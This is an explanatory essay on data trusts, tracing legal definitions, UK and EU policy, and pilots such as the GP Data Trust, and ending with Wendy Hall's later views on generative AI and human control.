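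The trust looks less attractive if a university asks for the readings free of charge for climate research. The trustee may have to refuse if the tenants would gain nothing from sharing the readings and the deed does not provide for it. The trustee of a charitable trust could agree, but then the tenants could not sue.

### Two meanings, and later law

In 2020 the ODI changed its definition of a data trust from a legal structure to "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data". Jack Hardinges, who led its work on data institutions, explained that the old wording had only implied the fiduciary duty. He thought other legal forms could impose such duties as well as trusts, so the ODI could continue without waiting for the lawyers to agree. His model was the National Trust, which looks after land and began in 1894 as a non-profit company.

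A year later, a working group took the opposite view in *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the government's AI Council. The report distinguished data trusts, which rest on trust law, from data cooperatives and from corporate and contractual mechanisms. The University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts* describes members pooling either their data rights or the beneficial interest in them. Under the report's classification, Hall and Pesenti's data trust is a contractual mechanism, not a data trust. This is odd, because the AI Council was one of the bodies ministers had asked to create data trusts.

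Lawyers still argue about whether data is property. *Data Objects New Things or No Thing More Than Ignis Fatuus* (2024) argues against proposals to extend property law to digital files, including one that would allow ownership of a file's "logical layer". Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be personal property even if it is neither a physical thing nor a right that a court can enforce, the two traditional categories. The Act leaves the courts to decide which things qualify. It helps owners of crypto-tokens most, because only one person can control a token at a time, whereas anyone with a copy of the heating readings can use them.

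The Act therefore probably does not turn ordinary data into property, but a data trust based on access rights does not require that. The Act also does not let people transfer their data rights to a trustee, which is the change that Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal needs most.

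## What happened to the idea after 2019, and what has Hall said since?

By early 2020, people were often asking the ODI for an example of a working data trust. Hardinges, replying for the ODI, could name plenty of organisations that look after data for other people, but only a few that might meet the ODI's definition of independent, fiduciary stewardship.

HiLo, for example, collects data from about 3,500 ships and turns it into safety advice for the shipping industry. It makes decisions about data that others have handed over, much as a trustee would. Hardinges thought some arrangements of this kind differed from a data trust mainly because nobody in them owed a fiduciary duty.

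His closest matches included UK Biobank and Truata, a data analytics company whose trust deed separates its governance from its assets and profits. UK Biobank is the stronger example, but it predates Hall and Pesenti's review by 11 years, so it did not result from their proposal.

Meanwhile, companies had started using the term "data trust" for their own products and plans. Two Canadian firms advertised a product for tracking and auditing data sharing as "the only proprietary data trust solution in the market". Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an independent data trust for the data from a district it planned to build in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the development in May 2020.

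Hardinges also warned that data trusts would often add "a fairly significant degree of friction" to data sharing. This makes sense if the trustee is independent and can refuse a request. But Hall and Pesenti had wanted data trusts mainly to make agreements quicker and cheaper.

### A data trust for food safety

The Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety in most of the UK, considered a data trust that would let food businesses and others share information about food standards. In the agency's *Food Data Trust Legal, Structuring and Governance Report* (2021), lawyers working for the University of Lincoln advised on how to set one up. They used "data trust" to mean any trust framework for digital collaboration, an even broader sense than Hall and Pesenti's.

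The lawyers set aside the legal trust because they believed it would make the project's aims harder to achieve. That left a contract or a company. Under a contract, each business would have to enforce the terms itself against every other business, so they expected data holders to insist on very specific terms. A company could grow and adapt more easily, but the businesses would have to trust it with some control over their data. If the founders wanted a separate organisation, the lawyers favoured a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders.

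They also warned that competitors who share sensitive information may break competition law, a risk that hardly arose in Hall and Pesenti's deal between one data holder and one data user. If the shared data led food companies to avoid a particular supplier, the supplier could complain of a collective boycott, and the competition regulator could fine the data trust as well as its members. The lawyers advised having preliminary rules in place before competitors even met to discuss the idea.

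The lawyers' advice on reuse resembled the findings of the ODI's pilots. A single food data trust might need several template agreements, depending on who provided the data and how sensitive it was. The trust would also need money to look after the data if it closed, although the lawyers expected the first contributions to be people's time rather than cash.

### Pilots that began with data subjects

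The Data Trusts Initiative, the Cambridge-based programme that Lawrence and Delacroix worked on, used money from the McGovern Foundation to support pilots of the other approach, the bottom-up data trust. Gardner (2022) announced the first two pilots that March, and a third dealt with patients' records.

Two architects, Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, led the pilot in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon. Residents were to decide together how to use local data, for instance to improve health or protect the environment. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* describes a year-long project to establish a community data trust, with workshops, local stories and a data competition. One item gave the population density of Torbay, the district that includes Brixham, as about 16 people per football pitch. Such activities are far removed from bargaining with a social network, but people are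 unlikely to pool their data rights before they know what those rights are and have some reason to care about them.

The second pilot accompanied Born in Scotland, a study of pregnancies and the babies born from them during the 2020s. It explored how participants, including young people, could have a say in the use of their data. A study of babies is a good case for a trustee because a baby can't exercise her own data rights, just as the six-year-old in the earlier example couldn't manage a house. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* lists an animation and an infographic from July 2023 that explain the idea and its possible use in health research.

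### The GP Data Trust

The third pilot grew out of an unusually large protest over patient data. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then looked after health data in England, announced a new system for collecting patients' records from general practitioners (GPs). The system would substitute codes for details that directly identified patients, and make the records available for research and planning unless patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and NHS Digital put the programme on hold.

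The patients had put collective pressure on a large organisation, as Delacroix and Lawrence hoped people could, but without a trustee they could only refuse. Nobody could offer NHS Digital the same records on terms the patients would accept. The GP Data Trust pilot examined whether a data trust could do this.

For *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (2024), Redhead, Bowden and colleagues surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs, interviewed 18 people and held two online focus groups with 22 participants in total. They reported that most participants were happy for researchers to use their records, especially if the NHS benefited, but objected to private companies profiting from them. Participants also resented the way the programme had begun, and one compared it to "a thief coming into the house".

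Participants generally liked the idea of a data trust. One wanted its board to consist mostly of the people who provided the data, while others worried that it would become another "little silo" or have "a compliant board of trustees". These views may not be typical, because the focus group members came from the mailing list of a patients' charity and at least ten had a professional or voluntary role connected with health or care. There was no central list of people who had opted out, so the researchers could not easily draw a representative sample.

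Redhead and colleagues recommended setting up a GP data trust as a charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form available since 2013. They preferred this form to a charitable trust because it can sign contracts in its own name, and a GP data trust would have to sign many. They also preferred it to an ordinary company, because company directors owe their duties to the company. The organisation could exclude drug companies from membership, or admit them as a separate class of voters and charge them a fee.

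This would give patients more influence than Hall and Pesenti's data trust, but not a trustee with undivided loyalty to them. The trustees would have to further the charity's purposes, and its beneficiaries would be the general public. If a drug company wanted the records for research that would help many people, and most of the patients who had provided them objected, the trustees might still have a duty to the public to say yes. Redhead and colleagues' suggested statement of purpose partly deals with this, because it promotes research "on terms acceptable to patients", but much would depend on that wording.

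GP practices control their own patients' records, so a data trust would also have to win over many of them, and their views would probably differ. The researchers could not even arrange the interviews they wanted with GPs, who were too busy.

Redhead and colleagues wrote that their study did not aim to establish a working data trust, and they left funding and some technical questions for later work. Gardner's description of the pilots' launch as part of a move from theory to "real-world deployment" was therefore too strong for this pilot.

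### Looking for a data trust

In 2021 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, commissioned the most systematic search for working data trusts. It published the results in *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*. Lawrence co-led the project, and GPAI's definition was close to his. In a data trust, as GPAI defined it, people pool their data or data rights and independent trustees with fiduciary duties oversee the bargaining with data users, so a deal between a hospital and a company would not have counted.

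The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute (2021) received survey responses from 22 practitioners, who were building or running data trusts or similar projects, and 23 experts on the subject. Nearly three-quarters of the 45 respondents worked in Europe. The survey listed six functions of a data trust, and on average the practitioners said their projects performed four or five of them. The least common function was appointing expert trustees.

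Seven practitioners said their projects did all six, so the researchers looked more closely. One practitioner had not named the project. Two projects were not yet active, two developed technology for data trusts, and the head of another preferred not to call it a data trust. This left Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain the data companies collect about them at work. The researchers could not tell whether it had trustees, let alone ones with fiduciary duties, and did not count it.

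The survey of 45 people could easily have missed a data trust somewhere, but the respondents worked on the subject, and some could give only imaginary examples when asked. The result also depends on GPAI's strict definition. Projects such as Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned by the drivers who contribute their data, were already giving people collective control without independent trustees. Some respondents thought the definition demanded too much by requiring fiduciary duties and so many safeguards.

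The missing trustees matter more than the other gaps. Pooling data is largely technical, but a trustee must accept legal responsibility for difficult decisions, and someone has to pay for that. GPAI's own summary, *Creating real-world data trusts*, acknowledged that the trustee's role needed further development.

The Aapti Institute also compared the law in 11 jurisdictions and found that Canada, Australia and South Korea had yet to recognise a clear right to data portability, without which a trustee would struggle to move members' data elsewhere. Kenya and South Africa had trusts, but their trust law had developed differently from England's. Places outside the English legal tradition would need some other arrangement, such as Quebec's own form of trust or Germany's savings banks, which have duties similar to a trustee's. A bottom-up data trust that worked in England would therefore need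 a good deal of redesign to work in Kenya or South Korea.

### What governments did instead

For a time, European policy seemed to be moving towards data trusts. Hardinges noted that, in its February 2020 data strategy, the European Commission had mentioned trusts as a promising kind of intermediary for personal data. In response to the Commission's draft Data Governance Act, the Data Trusts Initiative said that data trusts relied on trust law.

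The EU instead made rules for data intermediaries of any legal form. Since September 2023, the Data Governance Act has required companies that connect people or organisations that have data with those who want it to notify a public authority. A company must run this service through a separate legal entity and may not use the data for its own ends. If it helps data subjects exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests. These rules secure much of the independence the ODI wanted and also work in countries without trust law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the scheme voluntary.

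The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deals more with transferring data than with looking after it. It lets ministers require businesses in a chosen sector to send a customer's data to the customer or to a third party the customer has authorised, as banks already do under open banking. This could help a bottom-up data trust, since a trustee might be the authorised third party. However, a price comparison website might also be authorised, and it owes the customer no undivided loyalty.

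The government also plans a National Data Library to make public-sector data easier to use for research and AI. It is closer to the single national store that Hall and Pesenti avoided, although it addresses their complaint that useful public data is too hard to obtain.

Responsibility for these policies moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government merged the science and technology department with the business department and returned "digital" to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). A comment piece the following week, Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), warned that putting AI policy and data policy in different departments would make good decisions harder. Hall and Pesenti had treated access to data as part of AI policy, and a new programme of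 data trusts would now probably need both departments to agree.

### Hall's statements since the review

In an interview at an AI summit held in Brussels on 18 and 19 March 2019, Hall highlighted the UK's work on data trusts, according to the University of Southampton's *POLITICO AI Summit*. The ODI's pilots had almost two weeks left to run, so she could not yet draw on their results.

Some of the later support for data trusts came from bodies Hall belonged to. In September 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which included Hall, proposed a global framework for AI training data. It listed data trusts among the mechanisms that could help countries build their own AI industries, along with marketplaces for anonymised data and model agreements for sharing data across borders. Hall also sat on the AI Council, which published the 2021 report on legal mechanisms with the Ada Lovelace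 Institute. She now chairs the institute. Committee members often sign reports they would have written differently, so neither document is good evidence of Hall's own views.

In June 2025 two outlets published interviews with Hall, Poughia (2025) in *Conversations with Trailblazing Women* and Dallaway (2025) in *Professor Dame Wendy Hall*. Most of her answers are the same in both, so they are best read as one statement. She may have made it somewhat earlier, because in Poughia's version she discusses President Biden's talks with technology companies as if they were recent.

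Hall said that the data used to train generative AI was very biased, that much of what is on the internet is incorrect, and that a system will make something up when it does not know the answer. She concluded, "We can't trust the answers." She therefore wanted AI to be one member of a team that decides, for instance, how to handle a legal case or a medical diagnosis, with people keeping control.

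Hall compared generative AI to the pocket calculator, which had also alarmed people at first. She pointed out that finance employs more people than ever, although computers have replaced its paper ledgers, and she hoped for a four-day week.

Hall was less sure about regulation, and did not know whether companies should be allowed to regulate themselves. She said that Europe could influence American companies only when they did business in Europe, and that it lacked America's market power. Here she drew on *Four Internets*, the book she wrote with her Southampton colleague Kieron O'Hara.

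Neither interview mentions data trusts, but the questions were about generative AI in business and cybersecurity, so the omission doesn't mean Hall has given up on them. She made a broader argument about human control and data quality, which doesn't depend on anyone setting up a data trust.

Hall's remark that AI was "not clever enough to take over" has dated, because AI systems have become much more capable since then. Her point about biased data depends less on capability, since a capable system can still learn a false pattern from bad data. Keeping a person on the team only partly solves this problem. A doctor may notice one odd diagnosis but is unlikely to notice that a system is slightly worse for one group of patients across thousands of cases.

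Data trusts of the kind Hall proposed in 2017 would not have helped much with text from the internet. They rely on the data holder being able to control access and set terms, but companies could copy much of the web without asking. Hospital and GP records are different because companies still have to ask for them.

Whether people trust the arrangement also affects how biased the data from those records is. Devaney (2023), who led the GP Data Trust pilot, warned that patients who opt out leave gaps that could make research invalid. About 7 per cent had opted out in London, against 4 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out. An AI system trained on the remaining records would have less data on Londoners and people in their thirties. If a data trust persuaded some of them to share their records, the data would be easier to obtain,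 which was Hall's concern in 2017, and also less biased.
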